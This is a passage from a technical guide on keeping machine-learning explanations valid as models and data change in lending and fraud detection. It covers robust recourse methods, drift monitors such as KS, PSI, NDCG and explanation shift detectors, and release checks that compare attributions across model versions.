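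Their published scores are hard to compare because each paper chose its own model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six robust methods and two baselines on the same neural networks. It used 200 altered versions of each network, covering eight kinds of change such as new seeds, bootstrap samples and different architectures. The table gives average validity over all eight kinds, counting only advice that worked on the original model.

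| Method | What it protects against | Validity: HELOC | Distance: HELOC | Validity: breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Nothing | 52% | 0.44 | 68% |
| Nearest accepted record | Nothing | 83% | 0.86 | 95% |
| RBR | Worst case over shifted data | 67% | 0.49 | 77% |
| ROAR with LIME | Worst case over a local linear model | 93% | 0.48 | 95% |
| APΔS | Random weight changes within a bound | 95% | 0.36 | 59% |
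| BetaRCE | Sampled retrained models | 98% | 0.92 | 97% |
| RNCE | Every weight change within a bound | 99% | 0.95 | 99% |
| RobX, balanced setting | Unstable scores near the advice | 100% | 0.96 | 100% |

The Wachter method's 52 per cent on HELOC is close to the coin toss in the one-feature example. RobX was the most reliable method on all four datasets, but its advice was usually farther from the original input. More reliable advice was not always farther away, however, since APΔS gave closer and much more reliable advice than Wachter on HELOC.

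Validity can also hide failures that occur before any retraining. On a wine-quality dataset, 93 per cent of ROAR's valid advice survived, but only 73 per cent of its advice had worked on the original model. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore also report end-to-end robustness:

**end-to-end robustness = share of people who get advice × share of advice valid on the old model × validity after the change**

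For ROAR on the wine data, this was only 68 per cent.

The benchmark also shows when a bound on the weights is realistic. Random changes within such bounds altered 0.95 per cent of predictions, while bootstrap retraining altered 4.9 per cent. On the breast cancer data, 94 per cent of APΔS's advice survived the bounded changes, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from a new random initialisation. Kostrzewa and Zięba set APΔS's bound by briefly updating the existing network, which moved no weight by more than about 0.008. The weights of networks trained from new starting points differed by more than 80 times as much, and with a bound that wide APΔS found no advice for anyone tested.

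A bound on the weights therefore suits a network that the lender fine-tunes lightly, or a logistic regression with deterministic training, because the lender can measure how far the weights moved in past updates. For networks retrained from scratch and for tree ensembles, sampling retrained models is more informative. RNCE's advice survived almost every kind of retraining, but its certificate covered only tiny weight changes, so this result was observed in tests, not guaranteed by the certificate. None of the eight kinds of change used later data, so even RobX's near-perfect score doesn't show that its advice would survive an economic shift.

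### When advice changes the data

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that advises rejected programmers to show more activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Many could automate that activity without becoming better programmers. The retrained model would then give it little weight and reject them again.

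In an experiment by König and colleagues based on college admissions data, refitting the model on people who had followed standard counterfactual advice cut their acceptance rate by nearly 80 per cent. The rate did not fall for people who followed advice to change only causes of the outcome. The researchers deliberately made non-causal changes easier, so the size of the fall is not a forecast. An ordinary retraining test would miss the effect because its data include nobody who followed the advice. A lender can add simulated applicants who follow the advice when it retrains the model, but it must then estimate how many of them would repay.

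### Honouring the old advice

A safety margin puts the risk of a model update on applicants. The lender can take on that risk instead by approving anyone who follows its advice, whatever the new model predicts. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests a contract that lasts for a set period, or using an unchanged copy of the old model to assess that person's next application. *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive advice tool, issues a receipt with the date, the person's original data, the plan and a code that identifies the model version. The lender can later check that the receipt is genuine.

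Dutta and colleagues object that keeping past advice takes a lot of storage, though less would be needed if applicants held receipts. They also raise a fairness problem that receipts don't solve, which is that two people with almost identical records could get different decisions if only one had received advice.

The direct cost to the lender is roughly

**cost = approvals the new model would refuse × (their default risk − break-even risk) × loss per default**

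Suppose 40 people return with advice that the new model rejects. Their default risk is 12 per cent, the lender breaks even at 8 per cent, and each default costs £6,000 including lost interest. Honouring the promise would then cost the lender £9,600. In a downturn there might be 200 such people with a default risk of 25 per cent, and the cost would be £204,000.

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, argue that honouring every promise in a severe downturn could bankrupt a lender. They recommend that lenders state an expiry date or the economic conditions under which the promise lapses, and ideally the probability that they will honour it. They also propose adding past advice to the training data as examples of creditworthy applicants, so that the new model learns to accept them. That would probably raise validity, but the lender would be labelling these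 examples creditworthy because of its own promises, before seeing whether such people repay.

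## Monitoring the attributions of a deployed model as its inputs drift

A lender's model stays fixed between updates while its applicants change. The lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaults, but it can calculate attributions as soon as it scores an application. Comparing new attributions with old ones can therefore show that the model's scores now depend on different features, long before the lender can measure the model's accuracy on the new applicants.

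The routine has five steps:

1. Choose a reference period in which the model performed acceptably, and collect applications from it that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate and save their attributions, along with the model, the background dataset and the explainer's settings.
3. Collect the applications from each new window, such as a week or a month.
4. Calculate their attributions with the saved model, background and settings.
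5. Compare the two sets of attributions, and compare the inputs and scores as well.

The background used for monitoring has to stay fixed. In the loan example, the average debt ratio among applicants rose from 2.0 in March to 2.6 in September. Against the March background, the average debt attribution rises from 0 to 0.30, which is 0.5 × (2.6 − 2.0). If the lender refreshed the background in every window, the average would return to zero and hide the drift. The lender can still use recent applicants as a separate background for its letters.

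Explaining a fixed reference set again can detect changes to the model or the software, but not drift in the inputs. With the same model, the same background and an exact explainer such as TreeSHAP, the set's attributions can't change.

### Testing the inputs

Many monitoring systems test the inputs one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

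**KS statistic = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|**

where F(x) is the share of applicants with a value of x or less. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, divides the feature's range into bins and compares the share of applicants in each:

**PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share)**

Suppose the debt ratios of a lender's applicants change like this:

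| Debt ratio | Reference period | New window |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 40% | 40% |
| Above 3 | 20% | 40% |

In the reference period, 40 per cent of applicants had a ratio of 1.5 or less, compared with 20 per cent now, so the KS statistic is at least 0.20. The PSI is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.28, which is above the usual industry limit of 0.2 given in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026).

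Whether a KS gap is statistically significant depends on the number of records. With 100 applicants in each window, a gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 100,000 in each, a gap of 0.006 is enough, although no lender would care about a change that small. Amazon's paper on its monitoring tool, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), therefore describes tests of whether the two distributions differ by more than a chosen distance, rather than whether they differ at all.

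PSI has the opposite weakness, because small samples inflate it. Singh drew 30 daily batches from unchanged census data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. Chance explains much of this, because with ten equally full bins and a large reference sample, the average PSI for unchanged data is about 9 divided by the number of records in the batch, or 0.18 for a batch of 50.

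The KS test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. When Singh shifted people's ages, it detected drift on up to 90 per cent of the affected days. The false-alarm rate is suspiciously low, because fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's figures are also identical with and without a correction for multiple tests, so the software probably applied the correction in both cases.

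### What attributions add

A test for input drift doesn't account for how the model uses each feature. In Ozechi's fraud data, more than half of the 376 features had drifted in every later window, too many for an analyst to investigate individually. Attributions convert each change into its effect on the score, which is zero for a feature the model ignores. For example, if the average account age rises by two years and the average debt ratio by 0.6, the first change lowers the average loan score by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.30.

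In the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, which extends the work on explanation shift, Mougan Navarro (2025) simulates a model whose outcome depends on two features but not on a third. Raising the third feature by one standard deviation in 50,000 test records produced a significant KS result for that input but did not detectably change the distributions of the predictions or SHAP values.

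Attributions can also reveal changes that are missed by testing each input feature separately. In another of Mougan Navarro's simulations, a boosted-tree model learned to predict the product of two unrelated features. In the new data, each feature kept its own distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. KS tests on the inputs detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while KS tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When two features each average zero, the SHAP value of each is half of their product. A positive correlation makes the product positive on average, so both attributions rise on average.

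If the distribution of scores changes, the attributions must change too, because they add up to the score minus a constant. But testing the attributions one at a time can miss the change, as in this example adapted from one of Mougan Navarro's proofs. Suppose a score is one yes-or-no feature minus another, and each is "yes" for half of all applicants. In the old window the two features always match, so everyone scores 0. In the new window they always differ, so everyone scores 1 or −1. Each feature's attribution is still 0.5 for half the applicants and −0.5 for the rest, so only a test of both attributions together can detect the change.

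### The NDCG rule in Amazon SageMaker

Amazon's SageMaker platform has offered a ready-made attribution monitor. Its Clarify tool computes SHAP values, and Model Monitor compares the order of features in the training data with their order in live data. The comparison uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

**NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)**

Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the live data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. Dividing by the logarithm gives the top ranks more weight. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* says the system's developers wanted a fall in rank to count for more when the feature had been important in training. The score is 1 when the order is unchanged, and the system raises an alert when the score drops below 0.90.

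The AWS guide *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model. The training attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the order is reversed. The normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares the two rankings, is therefore (0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2) ÷ (0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2), or 0.69, and the system raises an alert.

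The rule is far less sensitive when the attributions are closer together. Suppose the loan model's global importance in training was 0.30 for the debt ratio, 0.22 for card utilisation, 0.20 for income, 0.19 for length of credit history and 0.09 for account age:

| Change in the live ranking | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Second and fourth features change places | 0.99 | No |
| First and second features change places | 0.95 | No |
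| First feature falls to last, and the others move up one place | 0.91 | No |
| Whole ranking reversed | 0.79 | Yes |

The first row shows the swap between card utilisation and credit history that changed the second reason in the applicant's letter. More worryingly, the debt ratio could go from the most important feature to the least important without triggering an alert. AWS describes the score as ranging from 0 to 1, but for these attributions it can't fall below 0.79, the value for a complete reversal. A limit of 0.90 is therefore about halfway down the possible range.

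The formula also uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size. If the debt ratio's importance tripled while the order stayed the same, the score would still be 1. The case study in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* tests the tool's bias alarms, not the 0.90 limit, so it provides no evidence that the limit suits any particular model.

Amazon closed Model Monitor and Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use them. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests replacing them with open-source tools that calculate PSI and KS statistics for every feature. By default, one of these tools raises an alert when more than 30 per cent of features have drifted, which would probably have happened in every window of Ozechi's data. For attributions, AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends computing SHAP importance on a schedule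 but gives no rule for comparing the results, so a lender that switches has to choose its own.

### The explanation shift detector

The detector proposed by Mougan and colleagues compares whole sets of attributions instead of rankings. It turns the comparison into a prediction problem:

1. Calculate the attributions of records from the reference period that the model did not train on, and label them "old".
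2. Calculate the attributions of records from the new window with the same model, and label them "new".
3. Mix the two groups and split the mixture in half at random.
4. On one half, train a classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from the attributions alone.
5. On the other half, calculate the classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen new record a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one.

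An AUC of about 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so it has found no shift. An AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The classifier's coefficients show which attributions it used, and so which features the analyst should investigate. The analyst can compute both the AUC and the coefficients without knowing who defaulted.

Suppose the debt ratio in the loan example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its average rises from 2.0 to 2.6 while nothing else changes. With a weight of 0.5, the debt attributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and rise by 0.30, or 0.6 standard deviations, so a classifier trained on the attributions would have an AUC of about 0.66. If instead only account age changed, rising by one standard deviation, and its weight were zero, a classifier trained on the inputs would have an AUC of 0.76, while one trained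 on the attributions would stay at 0.5.

This advantage depends on the weight being exactly zero. If the debt ratio had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, its average attribution would rise by only 0.006, a trivial change in the score, but the attribution's standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so the AUC would still be 0.66. In a linear model, the detector therefore does much the same as a classifier on the inputs the model uses. A fitted regression rarely gives an irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, so a lender should report the change in average attribution next to the AUC.

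A logistic regression can also miss some shifts. It can't separate matching from differing answers in the yes-or-no example, and it may not detect a wider spread of applicants' debt ratios around the same average. A small decision tree can detect both shifts. In Mougan Navarro's tests of one drift on 42 combinations of model and detector, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. Results are therefore comparable from window to window only if the lender keeps the same type of detector.

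### Comparing the detector with other monitors

Mougan Navarro gradually increased the drift to compare the detector with monitors of inputs, predictions and rankings. A good monitor's output should rise steadily as the drift increases. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's output and the amount of drift.

| Monitor | Rising correlation between two features | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
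|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The first column comes from simulated data in which the outcome depended on the product of two features. The KS test did badly because each feature's own distribution didn't change. The input classifier's low score may be due mainly to the choice of classifier, since a logistic regression on the raw features can't detect a change in their correlation.

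The other columns come from census income data. The training data excluded one ethnic group, which then made up a growing share of the new records. Here the KS test on the inputs did as well as the explanation shift detector, and it doesn't require an explainer. Attributions are more useful when the drift involves interactions between features or affects many features that the model ignores. NDCG did poorly in all three tests, particularly for the logistic regression.

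These correlations show whether a monitor's output follows the drift, but not how often the monitor would raise a false alarm or miss a real change at a given threshold. They also don't show whether the drift made the predictions worse.

Besides raising an alarm, the detector can identify the features behind a shift. In another experiment, Mougan Navarro trained models on Californian census records from 2014 and compared their explanations with those for each US state and Puerto Rico in 2018. For a model that predicted income, explanations shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where place of birth was the main cause. For a model that predicted employment, the detector identified citizenship and military service instead. An input test would have reported the same drift for both models in any feature they shared. In similar tests, decision trees with only one or two levels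 of questions showed almost no shift because they used so few of the features that had changed.

### Why concept drift leaves the attributions unchanged

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* describes attribution drift as a possible early sign of falling accuracy. It can be one only if whatever lowers the accuracy also changes the inputs. If rising interest rates make debt riskier while the same kinds of people keep applying, the applicant's debt attribution stays at 0.5, because neither the model nor the applications have changed and the attribution formula doesn't include defaults. The detector's AUC also stays at 0.5, even as the model underestimates the risk of more and more people.

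Mougan and colleagues state that their detector can't find concept drift without outcomes for the new records. Refining the explainer can't fix this. Once the outcomes arrive, a lender can train a second model on the new records and compare its attributions with the deployed model's. Mougan Navarro tested this by changing a simulated outcome from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂² while leaving the inputs unchanged. The distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions looked the same, but the SHAP values of the two models differed clearly.

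Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how much outcomes help. The study used simulated streams of 20,000 records with a change halfway through. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones detected covariate shift within 1,000 records but missed every pure concept change. Oda's own method trains two such classifiers, one on the inputs and one on the inputs and outcomes together, and calculates

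**evidence of concept drift = error of the classifier using inputs − error of the classifier using inputs and outcomes**

Ozechi's test for concept drift in the fraud data uses this logic. If there is no concept drift, the difference is zero, however far the inputs have drifted. Oda's method found every simulated concept change and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

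The method can't detect a change in the concept when the inputs have changed so much that they alone identify which window a record came from. Adding the outcomes can't improve that identification, so the difference is close to zero whether or not the concept has changed, and Oda reports the windows as incomparable.

Drift detection is delayed by as much as the outcomes are. Oda's monitor found concept drift after 1,300 records when outcomes were available immediately, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 records late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. If this pattern holds, a lender that receives 1,000 applications a month and waits a year for outcomes would find the drift after about 13 months.

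In practice, concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs. On INSECTS, a benchmark with five known changes in temperature, Oda found both kinds of drift at every change. An attribution monitor could therefore raise an alarm during concept drift, but the alarm would be a response to the change in inputs and would not show whether the model's reasons were still sound.

### When the top features hide a change

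A top-k list can stay the same even when drift has changed many of a model's decisions. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, including the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending, and then added noise to the test records without retraining. The table shows what happened to a random forest trained on COMPAS when they altered age and race. A false positive is a person whom the model wrongly predicted would reoffend.

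| Group | Drift | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Strong | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | Strong | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |
| Protected | Weak | 37.84% | 44.50% | 63.93% | 63.06% |
| Privileged | Weak | 10.17% | 13.23% | 67.98% | 67.70% |

Under strong drift, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for seven in ten people in the protected group who did not reoffend. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, because the model also missed fewer of those who did reoffend. The top features by SHAP importance stayed largely the same, and age was not among the top five before or after the drift, so an auditor who checked only that list would have found nothing wrong.

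Zafar and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of TreeSHAP, but the summary is at least part of the cause. They added noise to the same people's records, so the extra false positives must come from scores that rose past the cut-off, and the SHAP values for those scores must have changed too. Averaging the absolute SHAP values and keeping the top five discards most of that information.

In the loan model, for example, if the average account age falls by one year, the average score rises by 0.05, and the lender refuses some applicants who were just below the cut-off. Account age can still be the least important feature, in which case the top two, three or four features stay the same. The average signed attribution for account age, calculated separately for each group, would show the change. The study tested neither this measure nor the explanation shift detector.

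In several other cases, the unchanged list may have been correct. On a consumer spending survey, one kind of noise lowered the random forest's AUC only from 87.00 to 86.99 per cent, and the top five features kept their order. The study treats this as a failure to detect drift, but the model had lost almost no performance. On a crime dataset, where noise cut the random forest's AUC from 90 to 81 per cent, the overlap of the top three features fell to 20 per cent. Other unchanged lists were clear misses. On the spending survey, for example, a different kind of noise cut the boosted trees' AUC from 85 to 79 per cent without changing the top five features or their order.

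Top-k overlap also missed changes in order. On COMPAS, the random forest had the same top three features before and after one kind of noise, but two of them had swapped places.

FMMO, the framework that Zafar and colleagues propose, combines several signals. It checks the overlap and order of the top features, uses a classifier to detect drift in the inputs, and estimates performance from the model's confidence. It also trains a small decision tree to imitate the model and compares the tree's top features before and after the drift. If any signal crosses its limit, FMMO flags the model for an audit.

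The decision tree's top features changed much more than SHAP's. On the spending survey, where the random forest's AUC had barely moved, only 25 per cent of the tree's top five features overlapped. Zafar and colleagues trained a new tree on the noisy records and take the low overlap as a sign of sensitivity. Small trees are unstable under retraining anyway, so training another on a fresh sample without added noise would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

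The whole framework needs the same check. FMMO raised an alarm in all 22 reported results, including those in which performance hardly changed. None of the 22 was a control without drift, so the results can't distinguish FMMO from an alarm that is always on. Combining signals also makes false alarms more likely. If each of four independent signals had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in 19 per cent of windows with no drift.

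Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and suggest further tests without drift. A lender can run such a test before relying on any monitor by drawing several random windows from its own reference period and counting the alarms. It should also track false positives for each group once outcomes arrive, since no attribution monitor, including FMMO, can calculate them without outcomes.

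## Checking explanations after a model update

Monitoring a fixed model can show that its applicants have changed, but not how a new model would change the reasons they are given. To check this before a release, the lender can explain both models' predictions for the same records. If it also uses the same background data and explainer settings, any difference beyond explainer noise comes from the new model.

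### The release check

Suppose an update changes the loan model's weight on the debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.2 and its weight on length of credit history from −0.05 to −0.20. The applicant's original record then gives these attributions:

| Feature | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Card utilisation | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
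| Income | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Account age | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Both models score the applicant 0.95 above average, so the lender refuses her either way, but her credit history has replaced her debt ratio as the main reason. Comparing the two models' scores would not reveal this.

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, build a release check on this kind of subtraction. A lender using SHAP could run it as follows:

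1. Explain the reference set with both models, using the same background, explainer and output scale.
2. Subtract the old attributions from the new ones for each record.
3. Check that each record's changes add up to the change in its score minus the change in the background's average score. A mismatch means there is a technical error, such as explaining probabilities for one model and log-odds for the other.
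4. Compare the top reasons and the rankings separately for each subgroup, and for people whose decision stayed the same.
5. Retrain the old model on its original data with a new seed and measure how far its explanations move, as a control.
6. Review the records whose attributions changed a lot while their scores hardly changed.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested their version on 45 updates across five model types and three small datasets. The largest redistribution of importance came from increasing the maximum depth of boosted trees from three to five on breast cancer data. In some updates, the total change in attributions closely followed the change in the model's output, with a correlation of up to 0.998. That makes the update easier to understand, but exceptions matter more to a lender, such as the applicant whose attributions changed by 0.60 in total while her score stayed the same.

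Five of the updates were "cosmetic" and left the top ten features exactly the same. These are weak controls, because the two settings seem to define the same model. On the wine data, for example, a random forest considers three features at each split under either setting, because the square root and the base-2 logarithm of 13 both round down to three. The controls confirm that the check returns zero when nothing has changed, but the new seed in step 5 is needed to show how much explanations vary between two equally acceptable models.

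As in the retraining tests, the lender has to keep the reference set out of the training data, including for future updates. The set also becomes less representative of current applicants over time. Explaining a second sample of recent applicants with both models shows how the update affects them.

Comparing each release only with the one before can miss a slow change. In the 50-round retraining simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the ranking moved far from the original in many small steps. The lender should therefore also compare each new model with the first version it approved. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, similarly compare the current model with a saved reference version. They suggest letting users choose how large a change must be before the system explains it, because too many reports would overwhelm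 users and noise may soon reverse a small change. One measure they discuss, the average difference between the two models' predictions, would be a poor trigger on its own for a lender because it would be zero for the applicant in the table.

### Why fraud cases need their own comparison

Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, measured how much monthly retraining adds to the movement of explanations. The data came from Sparkov, a simulator of card transactions. One boosted-tree model trained on the first three months and then stayed fixed, while another design retrained the model every month on all the data so far. For each of 21 months, Wu calculated every feature's share of the total SHAP importance and compared it with the month before, using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

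**distance = √(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m))**

Here p and q are a feature's shares in the two months and m is their average. If card utilisation's share of importance in the loan model fell from 22 to 19 per cent and credit history's rose from 19 to 22 per cent, the distance would be 0.033. A seven-point swap between two features of similar size would give a distance of about 0.077.

| Transactions explained | Mean distance: fixed model | Mean distance: monthly retraining | Lowest Kendall correlation: fixed model | Lowest Kendall correlation: monthly retraining |
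|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Fraud | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The Kendall correlations compare each month with the first. Retraining increased the measured drift in every group. It tripled the distance for all transactions but raised it by only 30 per cent for fraud, so most of the change in fraud explanations occurred even without retraining.

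An average over all transactions hides this change in the explanations for fraud cases, because only about 0.5 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent. A random sample of 2,000 contains about ten of them. If a feature's average contribution fell by 1.0 among fraud cases and stayed the same elsewhere, the overall average would fall by only 0.005. Lenders face the same problem with refused applicants and small demographic groups, so they need enough reference records from each group to compare it separately.

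Small groups also produce noisier averages, which accounts for some of the gap in the table. Wu recalculated the fixed model's distance for all traffic with up to 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 transactions a month and got 0.017, 0.012 and 0.009. Since the distance shrinks as the sample grows, much of it must be sampling noise. The fraud figures are based on only 258 to 592 cases a month. If we extrapolate from Wu's three figures, a sample of 400 ordinary transactions would give a distance of roughly 0.026. Fraud explanations would then have moved about twice as much as the rest, rather than nearly five times as much. Wu gives no confidence bands, and the audit covers a single model on synthetic data.

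The retraining figures also combine several effects. Each month's explanations came from that month's model and transactions, so both the model and the records changed between measurements. The later models had much more training data than the early ones, so some of the change may be improvement. Running the release check on a fixed set of records would isolate the effect of the new model.

### What top alerts can and can't show

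Confirmed fraud labels arrive late, so a bank can't compare this month's fraud cases until well after the month ends. It can immediately explain the highest-scoring 1 per cent of transactions, but a new model also changes which transactions are in that group. Wu warns that comparing the groups therefore mixes changes in explanations with changes in selection.

Suppose the old model flags 80 transactions mainly for a large amount and 20 mainly for an unusual hour. The new model scores late-night transactions slightly higher and flags 50 for each reason. The share of alerts with amount as the main reason falls from 80 to 50 per cent, even if both models give the same main reason for every individual transaction.

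The bank can avoid this by using both models to explain every transaction that either one flags. For the release check, it can also use confirmed fraud from earlier months. Neither model was used to select these cases, but they won't include new kinds of fraud.

### Testing whether stored explanations still hold

A lender may have thousands of explanations on file from the old model, and staff may use them to answer questions or train new colleagues. A faithfulness test shows how well they describe the model now in force:

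1. Take the top k features from the stored explanation and replace their values with typical ones, such as training medians.
2. Score the altered record with the current model and measure how far the score moves.
3. Do the same with k features chosen at random.
4. Do the same with the top k features from the current model's own explanation.

If the stored features matter to the current model, replacing them should move the score much more than replacing random ones. For the applicant, with k = 2 and average values as the typical ones, the new model gives:

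| Features replaced | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Stored reasons: debt ratio and card utilisation | 0.50 |
| New model's reasons: credit history and card utilisation | 0.70 |
| Two random features, averaged over all pairs | 0.38 |

The stored explanation has 71 per cent of the new explanation's effect, and two features chosen at random have 54 per cent. The stored explanation therefore keeps only (0.50 − 0.38) ÷ (0.70 − 0.38), or 38 per cent, of the new explanation's advantage over random features. Correcting for the effect of random features matters most for models with few features.

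Ozechi ran this test on the IEEE-CIS fraud data, whose four later windows had clear input drift but no detectable concept drift. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the others. The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction's path through each tree and gives a feature more credit when its split leaves fewer records alongside the transaction. Ozechi replaced the top five features with their training medians and calculated

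**relative change = |score after − score before| ÷ |score before|**

| Measure | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, its own explanations | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% |
| Model trained only on window 4, its own explanations | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% |
| Effect of old explanations on an updated model, as a share of the updated model's own | 75% | 72% | 77% | 72% |

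The fixed model's faithfulness fell by 9.1 per cent from the first window to the last. For the third row, Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data up to each window and tested the fixed model's explanations on the retrained detector. These old explanations kept 72 to 77 per cent of the effect of fresh ones, and the gap did not widen as the data drifted further. Chance explains very little of this, because replacing the top five of 376 features from the old explanations moved the score about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing five random features.

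The 9.1 per cent fall is harder to interpret. The model trained on window 4 also had its lowest result on window 4, so distance from the training data can't be the whole cause. Replacing any five features may have had less effect on the later transactions. Importance also became slightly more spread out, with the top five features' share falling from 18 to 17 per cent. A fall in this measure can therefore mean that five features now account for less of the decision, rather than that the explainer chose the wrong five.

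Replacing the top five features changed the fixed model's score by at most 3.5 per cent and the updated models' scores by at most 4.1 per cent. An explanation that listed only a few features would therefore have left out most of what these detectors used.

Ozechi argues that explanations need their own monitoring because a detector's accuracy can hold up while they become less faithful. In this study, though, the fixed model's F1 score fell and the area under its precision-recall curve dropped by 46 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy monitor would have detected the problem. The study also covers only one dataset, one detector and one explainer. Explanations of one forest would probably also be imperfect for another trained on the same data with a different seed. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap between old and new explanations is due to the newer data.

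Ozechi advises generating new explanations after every update, which is sensible for anyone who wants to know how the current model works. But a letter about a refusal in March should still explain it using the March model, because the decision came from that model. The lender therefore has to store each explanation with the version of the model that produced it.

### Models that update after every record

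Some models have no releases to check because they learn from each record as it arrives. Recalculating importance from scratch after every update would be slow, and a calculation over the whole history would mix records from before and after a change. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, keep a running estimate instead. For each new record, they replace one feature's value with that of an earlier record and measure how much the model's error rises:

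**new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × rise in error**

A larger α makes the estimate quicker to react but noisier. At α = 0.01, records from before a sudden change still make up half of the estimate after 69 new records and 5 per cent after about 300. At α = 0.001, reaching the same levels takes about ten times as many records.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on an artificial data stream in which the rule for the correct classification used salary and age for the first 10,000 records, then education and age. The running estimate showed the change immediately, while calculations at fixed intervals left long gaps between results. The model also relied on commission, which neither rule used but which was linked to salary.

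The replacement values have to be recent. In a stream of electricity prices, Fumagalli and colleagues swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another. Estimates that drew replacements evenly from the whole history were badly wrong, because they fed the model values from before the swap. Estimates that drew replacements more often from recent records stayed close to the benchmark.

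*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) applies the same running average to a Shapley-based measure. For each record, it gives the model the features one at a time in random order and credits each with the resulting fall in error. The results add up to roughly the model's total improvement over always predicting the average, which makes them easier to interpret than permutation scores. However, iSAGE has to run the model several more times for every record. Both methods measure error, so neither can produce estimates until the outcomes arrive.

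A running estimate produces a series of values for each feature, and a gradual movement may be less worrying than a sudden jump. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, predict each value from the feature's recent level and trend, then calculate

**consistency = 1 − average of r² ÷ (τ² + r²)**

where r is the prediction error divided by the series' typical spread and τ sets the tolerance. In simulated data, the index located the windows in which the distribution changed, although the models' AUC never fell below 0.93. Those models stayed fixed, so the index still needs a test on models that update. It also penalises a steady trend very little, so a feature could gradually lose all its importance while the score stayed high.

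### Finding individual explanations that are out of date

Running averages describe the whole model. To keep individual explanations current, a lender would have to recalculate every customer's attributions after every update. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Johannes Haug and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid most of this work. SHAP values add up to the score minus a baseline, so if that difference changes for a record, at least one of its attributions must have changed too. The lender can check the difference without running an explainer.

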